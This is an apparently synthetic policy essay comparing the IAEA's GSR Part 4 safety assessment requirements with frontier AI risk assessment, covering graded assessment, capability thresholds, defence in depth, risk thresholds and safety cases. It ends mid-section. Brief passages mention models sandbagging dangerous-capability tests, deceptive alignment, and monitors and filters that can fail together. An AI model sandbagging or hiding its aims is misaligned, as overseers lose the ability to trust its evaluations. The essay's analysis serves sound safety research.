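# The IAEA's Safety Assessment Requirements (GSR Part 4) as a Model for Assessing Frontier AI

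## What the IAEA standard requires and how nuclear practice reached AI

GSR Part 4, *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) general standard for checking whether a facility or activity that gives rise to radiation risks is safe enough. Its 24 requirements apply to power reactors, research reactors, fuel plants, uranium mining, the transport of radioactive material and hospital X-ray rooms. The current edition was published in 2016 and predates the present concern with AI.

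Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have to decide before each release whether a system could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. They have few settled methods for making that decision. Nuclear operators have had to answer a similar question to a regulator's satisfaction for decades, and some researchers have looked to them for a model. Those researchers have taken less from the IAEA's standard itself than the frequent talk of an "IAEA for AI" suggests.

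### Where the standard sits and whom it binds

The IAEA publishes its safety standards in three tiers. The top tier is the Fundamental Safety Principles of 2006, which set out the objective and the principles of protection. The middle tier is the Safety Requirements, written as "shall" statements. The bottom tier is the Safety Guides, written as "should" statements, which recommend ways of meeting the requirements and allow equivalent alternatives. GSR Part 4 is in the middle tier, as one of seven parts of the General Safety Requirements (GSR), which also cover government regulation, management and emergency response. Other requirements apply to particular kinds of installation, so the operator of a power reactor works from GSR Part 4, the requirements specific to reactors, and guides that explain how to do particular types of calculation.

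GSR Part 4 has less legal force than its use of "shall" implies. According to the front matter of the first edition, *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (2009), the standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. For other operations, states may choose to adopt the standards, and many have. Some international conventions contain similar requirements that bind the countries that joined them. But regulating safety remains a national responsibility, and a typical reactor operator follows GSR Part 4 because a national regulator has adopted it or something close to it. Applying the standard's method to AI would also require a law or a regulator to make it binding.

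Regulators take the text seriously anyway because of how the IAEA develops it. IAEA staff and consultants write a draft, expert committees review it, member states comment, and a commission that includes senior government officials endorses the final version. The standard therefore reflects a consensus among governments about practices that many of them already follow.

The agency revised the standard once, after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. Its review turned up "no significant areas of weakness" and led to a small set of amendments. A set of training slides by an official in the agency's Safety Assessment Section, Poghosyan (2025), in *IAEA General Safety Requirements GSR Part 4 (Rev.1)*, lists five areas of change:

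- margins to withstand external events
- margins to avoid cliff edge effects, where a small change in conditions tips a plant abruptly into a severely abnormal state
- several facilities or activities on one site
- resources that those facilities share
- human factors in accident conditions

Every item seems to reflect the Fukushima accident. A tsunami higher than the plant's defences flooded the backup power of several reactors at once, and the crews had to work in dark control rooms.

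The finding of no significant weakness calls for some caution because the IAEA was judging its own text. Operators and regulators can also apply a sound standard poorly. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, made that point in the 2009 foreword, writing that safety standards are "only effective" if people apply them properly. The agency planned to begin the next revision in 2026.

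### The process from preparation to repetition

GSR Part 4 requires a safety assessment for every application of technology that creates radiation risks. The operating organization, which runs the facility, is responsible for the assessment and cannot delegate that responsibility, although designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties of their own. Requirement 1 calls for a graded approach, in which the scope and detail of the assessment match the size of the possible risk.

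The operator first has to prepare for the assessment by identifying and securing the necessary people, data, analytical tools and safety criteria (Requirement 5). Setting the criteria this early matters because an operator who had already seen the results could choose criteria to fit them.

Next the assessors identify the possible radiation risks (Requirement 6). "Possible" here refers to the worst consequence that could occur if no safety system or protective measure worked, so the assessors must consider the hazard itself before they take any safeguards into account.

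The assessors then examine the features of the facility that affect safety (Requirements 7 to 12). They start with safety functions, which are the things that must keep working, such as the cooling of a reactor's fuel. Equipment, a physical barrier, a natural property of the design or a human action may provide each function, and the assessors check whether the provider is reliable enough, has backups, and is independent of other parts that might fail with it. They examine the site, including the surrounding population, the natural hazards, and how radioactive material would spread. They also check the radiation protection measures and the engineering, which should use robust and proven designs as far as is reasonable. The human factors they assess include procedures, training, minimum staffing and, where appropriate, safety culture, which Poghosyan calls a "challenging task" to assess. The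 assessment must cover the facility's whole life, including the period after closure for a waste repository.

After this inventory, assessors must check defence in depth (Requirement 13), which means layers of protection arranged so that if one fails, the next should hold. They then carry out the safety analysis (Requirements 14 to 19), working out what can go wrong in each state of the plant, how often, and with what consequences. They must combine deterministic analysis, which tests the design against fixed rules and assumed accidents using cautious assumptions, with probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often chains of failures will lead to harm. They must also define criteria for judging the results, test how far uncertainty could change the conclusions, validate their computer codes, and use data from actual operation.

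The operator records the results in a safety report (Requirement 20). It then arranges for qualified people other than the original assessors to verify the assessment (Requirement 21) before relying on it or sending it to the regulator. The regulator carries out its own review, and the facility may begin operating only once the operator has demonstrated, to the regulator's satisfaction, that the safety measures are adequate.

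Under Requirement 22, the operator must plan, organise, audit and review the process that produces the assessment. Requirement 23 covers the use of the finished assessment, from which the operator derives the maintenance and inspection programme, the operating procedures and the competences that staff need. For example, if the analysis assumed that a pump starts within a certain time, somebody has to keep testing that it does. Under Requirement 24, the operator must review and update the assessment periodically, as equipment ages, designs change and knowledge grows. The slides give the reason: "The safety assessment in itself cannot achieve safety." It helps only while its assumptions hold and it describes the facility as it actually is.

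Little in this sequence depends on nuclear physics, which is a large part of its appeal as a model. An AI developer could prepare, identify hazards, analyse, document and verify in the same order. Some steps are harder to transfer, however. The preference for proven designs hardly applies to AI, because each product is new and nobody fully understands its inner workings. Site assessment also needs reinterpretation. The closest equivalent to a site is probably the setting of release, meaning who can reach the model and how, which can change overnight, unlike the population around a power station.

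### Safety assessment, safety analysis and safety case

Three similar terms cause confusion when people apply nuclear ideas to AI. Safety assessment means the whole process just described, from preparation to periodic review. Safety analysis means only the part that identifies possible failures and estimates their frequencies and consequences. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

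Most writers on AI have taken up the safety case, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives it the fullest general treatment in the field. The paper stresses that a safety case concerns outcomes, so a developer has to explain why the evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Until it does so convincingly, the system is assumed to be unsafe, even if the developer has run the best available tests or followed an approved design. The nearest counterpart in GSR Part 4 is the required safety report, which records the results and findings of the assessment, whereas a safety case has to spell out the reasoning that leads from those findings to the conclusion.

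Safety cases were first developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. The method later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Some safety engineers, including Nancy Leveson of MIT, have warned that a safety case can create false assurance, because a good one is difficult to write and review.

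AI companies began from a different document, the frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. It usually sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. In 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system, so the framework is closer to a nuclear operator's standing policy and the safety case to the file on a single reactor. As Buhl and colleagues point out, showing that a model complies with the framework does not complete the safety case. The developer must also justify the framework, for instance by arguing that a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

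### Safety standards and safeguards

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards system than for its safety standards. Under safeguards, inspectors verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Inspectors checking for missing plutonium and engineers assessing a reactor's cooling pumps can each work without the other's findings. Safeguards address what a government might intend to do, while GSR Part 4 addresses harm from radiation and requires the operator to carry out the safety assessment.

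Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are about inspection or international institutions more generally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is a detailed example. It proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise national rules, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. Countries without a certified regime would lose access to the most advanced AI chips, an arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

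*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects objections to the IAEA model. Critics argue that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and that states do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. These are serious objections to international inspection, but they have little bearing on GSR Part 4, under which the operator, who already has full access to the system, does the assessment. A further objection, that AI development moves faster than institutions can respond, does apply to GSR Part 4, because it complicates any procedure that must be repeated whenever the system changes.

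### How nuclear practice reached AI

Hatz's review gives the best overview of academic work connecting the two fields. It covers 43 works that explicitly use nuclear history, theory or institutions to draw lessons for AI governance, which Hatz found by searching scholarly databases and the web. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last is close to the subject of GSR Part 4. Hatz discusses seven works in that area, all from 2024 or 2025, and describes it as relatively new.

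Their proposals overlap with the standard in several places. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset limits. Judge and colleagues call for oversight throughout a system's life. Ortega recommends that developers define reportable incidents in advance, which would supply the kind of operating data needed under Requirement 19. The models for effective oversight in this literature are mostly national agencies, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the US aviation regulator, rather than the IAEA.

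Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against the complaint that the technologies differ too much, arguing that much of its value does not depend on close similarity. Researchers can borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, learn from nuclear failures, and use the radical plans of the 1940s to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. That seems right for most of the 43 works. It offers less support for using GSR Part 4 as a template, because that would transfer a procedure directly, and Hatz accepts that close similarity matters for direct transfer. The case for the standard therefore has to be made separately for each requirement.

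Direct borrowing from the IAEA's safety work is rare. The clearest example is Cha (2024), *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, which draws lessons from the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations. Cha sees useful functions in the agency's experience but also stresses the limits of the comparison, including that private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled the early nuclear industry. Cha's aim is an international framework rather than a method for one developer to assess one system. Belfield borrows something smaller but more concrete, suggesting that a company might have to submit a structured case that a large training run is acceptably safe before starting it. Belfield cites an entry on safety cases in the IAEA's online wiki as the nuclear precedent. No frontier safety framework appears to cite GSR Part 4 by number.

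Most of the nuclear practice that reached AI proposals came indirectly, through national regulators and general safety engineering. Buhl and colleagues take their nuclear examples from the British Office for Nuclear Regulation and the NRC. From British practice they take the idea that the regulator should comment on early drafts of a safety case instead of waiting for the finished document. Defence in depth also came through a national regulator. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) adapt the NRC's definition, then take cybersecurity as their main model because they consider it an especially rich source of material for AI developers. The IAEA's guides on probabilistic analysis are another indirect route. They were written to help operators meet GSR Part 4, and a researcher may take a method from them without ever reading the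 standard.

AI proposals that borrow from the IAEA standard only indirectly can still resemble it closely in substance. The IAEA's standards are meant to reflect the best practices of its member states, so an AI safety case modelled on British nuclear licensing and an assessment under GSR Part 4 have common origins.

Other AI practices resemble the IAEA standard, but nothing in them points to a nuclear origin. Rules that demand more scrutiny of AI models trained with more computing power resemble the graded approach, and companies' retesting of their models resembles what Requirement 24 calls for. Aviation, medicine and finance also match scrutiny to risk and revisit old approvals. In at least one important case the source is not nuclear practice, since Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act draws its approach to risk management from product safety law.

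In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called for AI companies to run like nuclear plants. Taken literally, this would require more than any of the proposals above, because a nuclear plant's operator must satisfy a regulator that its safety measures are adequate before the plant may start, and must continue to do so for as long as it runs.

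## Matching the depth of assessment to the size of the hazard

Requirement 1 of GSR Part 4 lets the depth of a safety assessment vary with the hazard, so the standard can cover both hospital X-ray rooms and power reactors in 38 pages. The IAEA lists this graded approach among the standard's points of special emphasis. AI poses a similar problem, because developers release far more models than anyone could examine in depth, and most of those models could do little harm.

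### How the standard sets the depth

The depth of a safety assessment depends mainly on the size of the possible risk. Assessors consider normal operation, foreseeable faults and accidents, and must include very unlikely events with grave consequences. An operator therefore cannot justify a shallow assessment by arguing that a disaster is improbable.

The depth of assessment also depends on a facility's maturity and complexity. A mature facility uses proven designs and procedures, and its assessors can draw on operating data from similar facilities. A complex facility has many processes to control, or parts that staff cannot easily reach to inspect and repair. If two facilities have the same possible risk, the less mature or more complex one needs a more detailed assessment.

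The operator and the regulatory body agree on the scope before work starts, which makes it harder to trim the work once awkward questions come up. But as the assessors learn more about the risks, they must reconsider the grade and adjust the remaining work.

Under a footnote to Requirement 6, assessors judge the possible risk as if no safeguard worked. Without this rule, the reasoning would be circular. A reactor with excellent safeguards would count as a small hazard, so the operator would examine the safeguards only lightly, and nobody would have good grounds for believing they were excellent.

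A short assessment is usually enough for an X-ray room, with shielding calculations, a check of the interlocks and a review of procedures. The tube emits radiation only while it has power, and there is no radioactive material to escape. If the shielding, the door interlock and the timer all failed, a patient or radiographer could receive a harmful dose, but the town outside would be unaffected. Thousands of similar rooms have also run for decades.

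A power reactor contains a large stock of radioactive material, and its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. Without cooling or containment, an accident could contaminate land many kilometres away. The assessment therefore has to cover a wide range of accidents in detail, even if a well-run reactor is less likely than the X-ray room to injure anyone in a given year. Both operators go through the same steps, but each step takes more work for the reactor.

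### Capability thresholds as grades

AI developers grade their models mainly by the capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by a non-profit that tests AI models, includes 2025 versions from the three leading US developers:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) had one threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher one for a model that could substantially help state weapons programmes.
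- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) used the label "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for those that could open up new ones.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) set "critical capability levels" for misuse, for speeding up AI research and for undermining human control.

Companies revise these documents often, so the wording of any one threshold may not last long.

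A capability threshold mainly determines which safeguards a model needs, whereas a grade under Requirement 1 determines how thoroughly the operator must assess the facility. A developer also has to do much of the testing before it knows which side of a threshold a model falls on. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore started with a preliminary check. A model needed the full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or if six months' worth of other improvements had accumulated. That rule is closer to the graded approach than the thresholds are, because it determines how much assessment to do.

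Developers also have a partial counterpart to the footnote on possible risk. OpenAI and Anthropic test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. These tests show what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

Refusals are only one safeguard, though. Following the footnote strictly would also mean assuming that a thief had copied the model and trained it further, and that nobody was monitoring its use. OpenAI came close to this in August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models for download. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold. Once a model is available for download, its developer can no longer enforce safeguards, so the worst case could realistically happen.

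### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these documents. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. It gives each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues that combines practice in nuclear power, aviation and banking with newer practice in AI, so nuclear methods influenced them indirectly.

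Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, was 54%. This ceiling was highest for governance (75%, compared with a median of 20%) and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation (39%, compared with a median of 17%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still be under development.

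Several of the weaknesses relate directly to Requirements 1 and 6. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, because their frameworks concentrate on a few set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. Assessors cannot use a threshold to grade a model if they cannot tell whether the model has crossed it.

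Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so that a dangerous capability counted for less if a rival's model already had it. There is a reasonable argument for this in some cases, since withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent one is freely available. But this argument would not change a grade under GSR Part 4, because a second reactor nearby does not make the first one less hazardous. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together.

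These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, and they depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. All six researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had rated such frameworks before, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. A low score is still informative, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a commitment it has not made.

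The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a newer and broader comparison, grades companies in six areas of safety practice and ranks the top companies in a similar order. Anthropic again came first overall, but OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

### Grading two models by the standard's factors

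Assessors could use the factors in Requirement 1 to grade both a small model that looks for faults in photographs of circuit boards and a new frontier model that can write software, use the web and run for days without supervision.

| Factor | Circuit-board model | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible risk without safeguards | Faulty boards reach customers | Help with weapons or major cyberattacks, or harmful actions that nobody can stop in time |
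| Very unlikely events with grave consequences | Few, unless the boards go into safety-critical equipment | Several, including a lasting loss of human control |
| Maturity | Long experience with similar models, and test photographs with known answers | New abilities, little operating data and poorly understood inner workings |
| Complexity | One kind of input and one kind of output | Many tools, users and settings, and possibly many copies working together |

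For the circuit-board model, a few pages might be enough. The developer would report the error rate on a good sample of photographs, state which products the boards go into, and plan a new test for whenever the factory changes its cameras. If the factory began making boards for pacemakers, the possible risk would rise and the developer would have to grade the model again. Even a small model could need a very thorough assessment if it were trained to design viruses.

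The frontier model is in the top grade on possible risk alone, and its low maturity should make the assessment more demanding still. Assessors of a familiar reactor design can use evidence from decades of operation at similar plants, but a developer with a new kind of system has to produce most of the evidence itself. Experience with its previous model helps only where the two models behave alike, and it helps least in assessing the new abilities, which are usually the reason for building the new model.

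In discussions of AI, people more often treat immaturity as a reason for patience. Stelling and colleagues write that the low scores "may be natural given the nascency of AI risk management". That is a fair explanation of the scores, but under GSR Part 4 a lack of proven practice is a reason to ask for a deeper assessment. Developers could reply that nobody can demand methods that do not exist yet. The uncertainty would still remain, and they would have to compensate for it in another way, such as a smaller release, a wider safety margin or a delay.

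### A proposed national hazard scale

Frontier developers each write their own thresholds, so a "High" model at one company has no exact equivalent at another. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US policy proposal from November 2026, would replace these private scales with a public one. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for implementing them. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

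The proposal cites two precedents, the Energy Department's three hazard categories for its nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Energy Department's Category 1 is for facilities where an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, Category 2 for significant consequences on the site, and Category 3 for consequences close to the source. To categorize a facility, officials start from the quantity of each radioactive material present and assume that nothing would reduce a release, much as the IAEA's footnote requires.

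The biosafety levels seem the better precedent for AI. Biologists have no single quantity like radioactivity to measure, so they judge how easily an organism spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists, and what the laboratory plans to do with it. An AI hazard scale would need the same kind of judgement about abilities and uses. But biologists usually work with organisms they have already studied, and six months is a short time to agree on levels for abilities that no model has yet shown.

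A common scale would give regulators and courts a shared reference point they currently lack. But a few fixed levels are cruder than the approach in GSR Part 4, where two facilities with the same possible risk can be assessed in different depth if they differ in maturity or complexity.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material breaks down

A reactor operator can calculate the stock of radioactive material before the plant starts, from the amount of fuel, the power level and the time the fuel will spend in the core. That stock limits how severe an accident can be. An AI developer mostly learns what a model can do by testing it after training, and failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Some models may also deliberately perform badly in tests of dangerous capabilities (known as sandbagging), which makes it harder to know whether such tests are valid.

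The hazard can also grow after the assessment. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) can call for new safeguards even when the model itself stays the same. A new way of prompting can have a similar effect. Unlike the radioactivity of a reactor's fuel, a model's hazard can increase because of ideas developed outside the organization that built it.

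Legislators usually rely on the amount of computation used in training, because developers can estimate it in advance. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, that would forbid developers to deploy systems trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme. But computation is a weak measure of hazard, more useful for initial screening than for grading. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed limit misses more capable models every year. It would also miss the small virus-design model.

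The footnote itself is also hard to apply to AI because, without a physical limit, assessors could imagine a catastrophe for almost any general-purpose model. If every model receives the top grade, grading is useless. Capability tests have to set the limit that the stock of radioactive material sets at a reactor. They can set it only roughly, so it makes sense to leave a margin below each threshold, as Stelling and colleagues recommend.

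AI developers have also mostly decided for themselves how thorough their assessments should be, while a nuclear operator must agree the scope of its assessment with a regulator. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards.

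US practice has since moved in that direction. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) described a system under which the federal government in effect licenses some models. The administration had not published the framework behind the system, and Conner listed which models it covered as an open question. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials select models by hazard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before Congress would write into law a government power to block dangerous models.

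### The dispute over grading in nuclear regulation

Nuclear specialists disagree about how well their field matches effort to hazard. In November 2025 the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-appointed panel led by the economist John Fingleton, found that the regulatory process had become heavier than the risks warranted. It blamed overlapping regulators and a risk-averse culture. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to revise its regulations, and the commission proposed an overhaul in September 2026.

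In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the safety engineers Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf warn of the opposite danger, loosening nuclear rules to provide electricity for AI.

Requirement 1 partly supports both sides. If an operator has to spend as much effort on a small hazard as on a large one, the assessment does not follow the graded approach, and the taskforce is right to object. But demand for electricity is not a factor in setting the grade. A small reactor of a new design, the kind that some technology companies hope will power their data centres, contains less radioactive material than a large one, which lowers the possible risk. Its safety systems do not count at this stage, however good they are, and the lack of operating experience calls for a more detailed assessment. The assessment could reasonably be lighter than for a large reactor, but by less than the difference in size suggests.

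AI rules could also become too burdensome, most likely for small developers whose harmless models fall under a poorly written definition. There is little sign of this yet for frontier models. The UK taskforce criticised a system that had added requirements over decades, whereas the median frontier safety framework met less than a fifth of the criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied.

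## Showing that a system is safe: scenarios, barriers and probabilities

Once the operator and the regulator have agreed how deep an assessment should go, the operator has to show that the facility is safe. Requirements 7 and 13 to 18 of GSR Part 4 cover this work. Much of it requires conclusions about accidents that have never happened, and AI developers now have to do the same.

### Safety functions and accident scenarios

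The analysis starts from the safety functions (Requirement 7). A reactor's three main safety functions are controlling the chain reaction, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. The list is short because it follows from physics. If all three functions are maintained, very little radiation can reach the public.

AI has no agreed equivalent. A developer might propose withholding dangerous help from people who would misuse it, keeping the model within its permissions, and being able to shut it down. But with all three in place, a model could still do harm, for instance by giving bad medical advice to millions of people.

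The assessors then draw up a set of accident scenarios. Under paragraph 4.51 they must justify the set and show that it is sufficiently complete. Reactor analysts use event trees to trace an event, such as a burst pipe, forward to its possible outcomes, and fault trees to trace a failure back to its causes. They can defend the result because they know a reactor's parts and the physics that governs them, and can check the result against decades of operators' records.

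*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment is harder for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine the failure rates of the parts, but they cannot do this with a neural network. An AI system may also fail by a route that nobody put in the diagram. In the paper's method, assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, including its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the things it can reach and act on, and ask what harm each could lead to. They then trace pathways from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system.

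This makes the search more orderly, but it cannot show that the search is complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may favour events that attracted attention over those that were most likely or most severe. Past incidents also provide little evidence about abilities that no earlier model had.

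### Five levels of defence

Under Requirement 13, assessors check that the operator has made adequate provision at each of five levels of defence in depth. The levels below are the standard nuclear ones, and the AI examples match them only roughly.

| Level | Purpose at a reactor | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through cautious design and good construction | Removing dangerous material from training data, and training the model to refuse |
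| 2 | Detect and correct departures from normal operation | Filters on requests and answers |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | A monitor that halts an AI agent or suspends an account |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident and keep the containment intact | Isolating the model or withdrawing it from use |
| 5 | Reduce harm from a release through emergency response | Warning the authorities, repairing vulnerable software, treating victims |

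The levels should be as independent as practicable. A model that people can download keeps only the first and the last.

It is also hard to know how well each level works for AI. A reactor operator can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards are recent and that some have no sustained record of use.

Assessors must also confirm, where practicable, that there are adequate margins against cliff edge effects (paragraph 4.48A, added after Fukushima). AI abilities can have cliff edges too, because a modest improvement at each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of completing it. A model that must get all 20 steps of a task right succeeds about 12% of the time if it is 90% reliable at each step, and about 82% of the time if it is 99% reliable.

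Developers can leave a margin for later gains in a model's ability. In a sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues say this margin should cover later gains in ability, weaknesses in the tests and ways around the safeguards. Nobody has a well-tested method for deciding how wide the margin should be.

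### Fixed rules, probabilities and limits

Requirement 15 calls for both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. In a typical deterministic calculation, the analyst assumes that a large cooling pipe breaks, outside power fails and one backup pump does not start. The fuel must still stay below a set temperature. The probabilistic analysis covers many more combinations of failures, including ordinary ones that the rules may not cover, and estimates how often each would damage the core.

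AI developers mostly use the deterministic approach. A capability test with a pass mark applies a fixed rule, and testing a model without its refusals reflects a cautious assumption. Few developers estimate how often their models will contribute to a disaster.

Under Requirement 16, the operator must define criteria for judging safety, but the standard sets no numerical risk limit. In 1999 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the IAEA, gave a target for existing reactors of less than about one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, and one in 100,000 for future designs. British regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

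Koessler and colleagues argue that AI companies should set limits of this kind, called risk thresholds, on how likely a given harm is allowed to be. A company needs some idea of acceptable risk to decide where to set its capability thresholds. But estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that a strict numerical rule would be a mistake, and it would reward companies for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. US nuclear regulators have used risk limits in a similar way, to work out which safety measures to require.

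That seems a sensible compromise for now, though the company's safety case would still have to justify the thresholds.

Wisakanto and colleagues go further and ask assessors to estimate the risk itself. Because precise figures would be spurious, assessors use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. This approach fits Requirement 17, under which analysts must examine how uncertainty affects their conclusions. But if a path to disaster has five steps and each probability could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere within a 100,000-fold range. Such an estimate may still help a developer compare two pathways or find the weakest assumption, but it can rarely show that a model meets a strict limit.

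### Safety cases based on inability

An AI safety case combines these pieces. Buhl and colleagues divide one into four parts: the scope (which system, in which setting), the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Their sample objective, with a number meant only as an illustration, is to keep the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million a year.

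The sample case relies on an inability argument, in which the developer claims that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, is the fullest early example and deals with cyberattacks. Under this template, the developer identifies ways a model could enable an attack, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and specifies how to run the tests. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it could not enable a real attack either.

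An inability argument is the simplest kind to make because it requires no evidence about safeguards or the model's intentions. It stops working once a model could cause a catastrophe. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, or that the model will not use its abilities in that way. Developers increasingly need these harder arguments for the strongest models of 2026.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this whole body of work from the standpoint of safety engineering. They find that the cyber template places test results directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. That argument would need to explain why a model that failed in the laboratory would also fail for a criminal with better tools and more time.

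More broadly, they complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They write that AI developers tend to call a model safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. GSR Part 4 supports this criticism, since it requires assessment from the design stage onwards. But aircraft engineers have theories that connect a design decision to its effect on safety, and AI developers mostly do not. Until they do, their safety cases will have to rely on tests more than safety engineers would like.

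Feakins and colleagues also sketch an alternative argument, which starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact and divides it between two hazards. One is the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence.

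They work through the weapons hazard in more detail. The developer cannot remove all the weapons-related material from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including a greater tendency to flatter users, which is a side effect of training on human feedback.

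The sketch shows what a developer did and why better than the cyber template does, but it is still far from meeting the IAEA standard. It covers two hazards, but paragraph 4.51 calls for a sufficiently complete set. It cites general research, but an operator would need results for its own system. Its two training methods act on the same model, so a trick that defeats one may well defeat the other.

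### When safeguards fail together

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, and each attempt must get past three safeguards: the model's refusals, a filter on its answers and a monitor that reviews the conversation. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts:

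10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 successes a year, or one a century.

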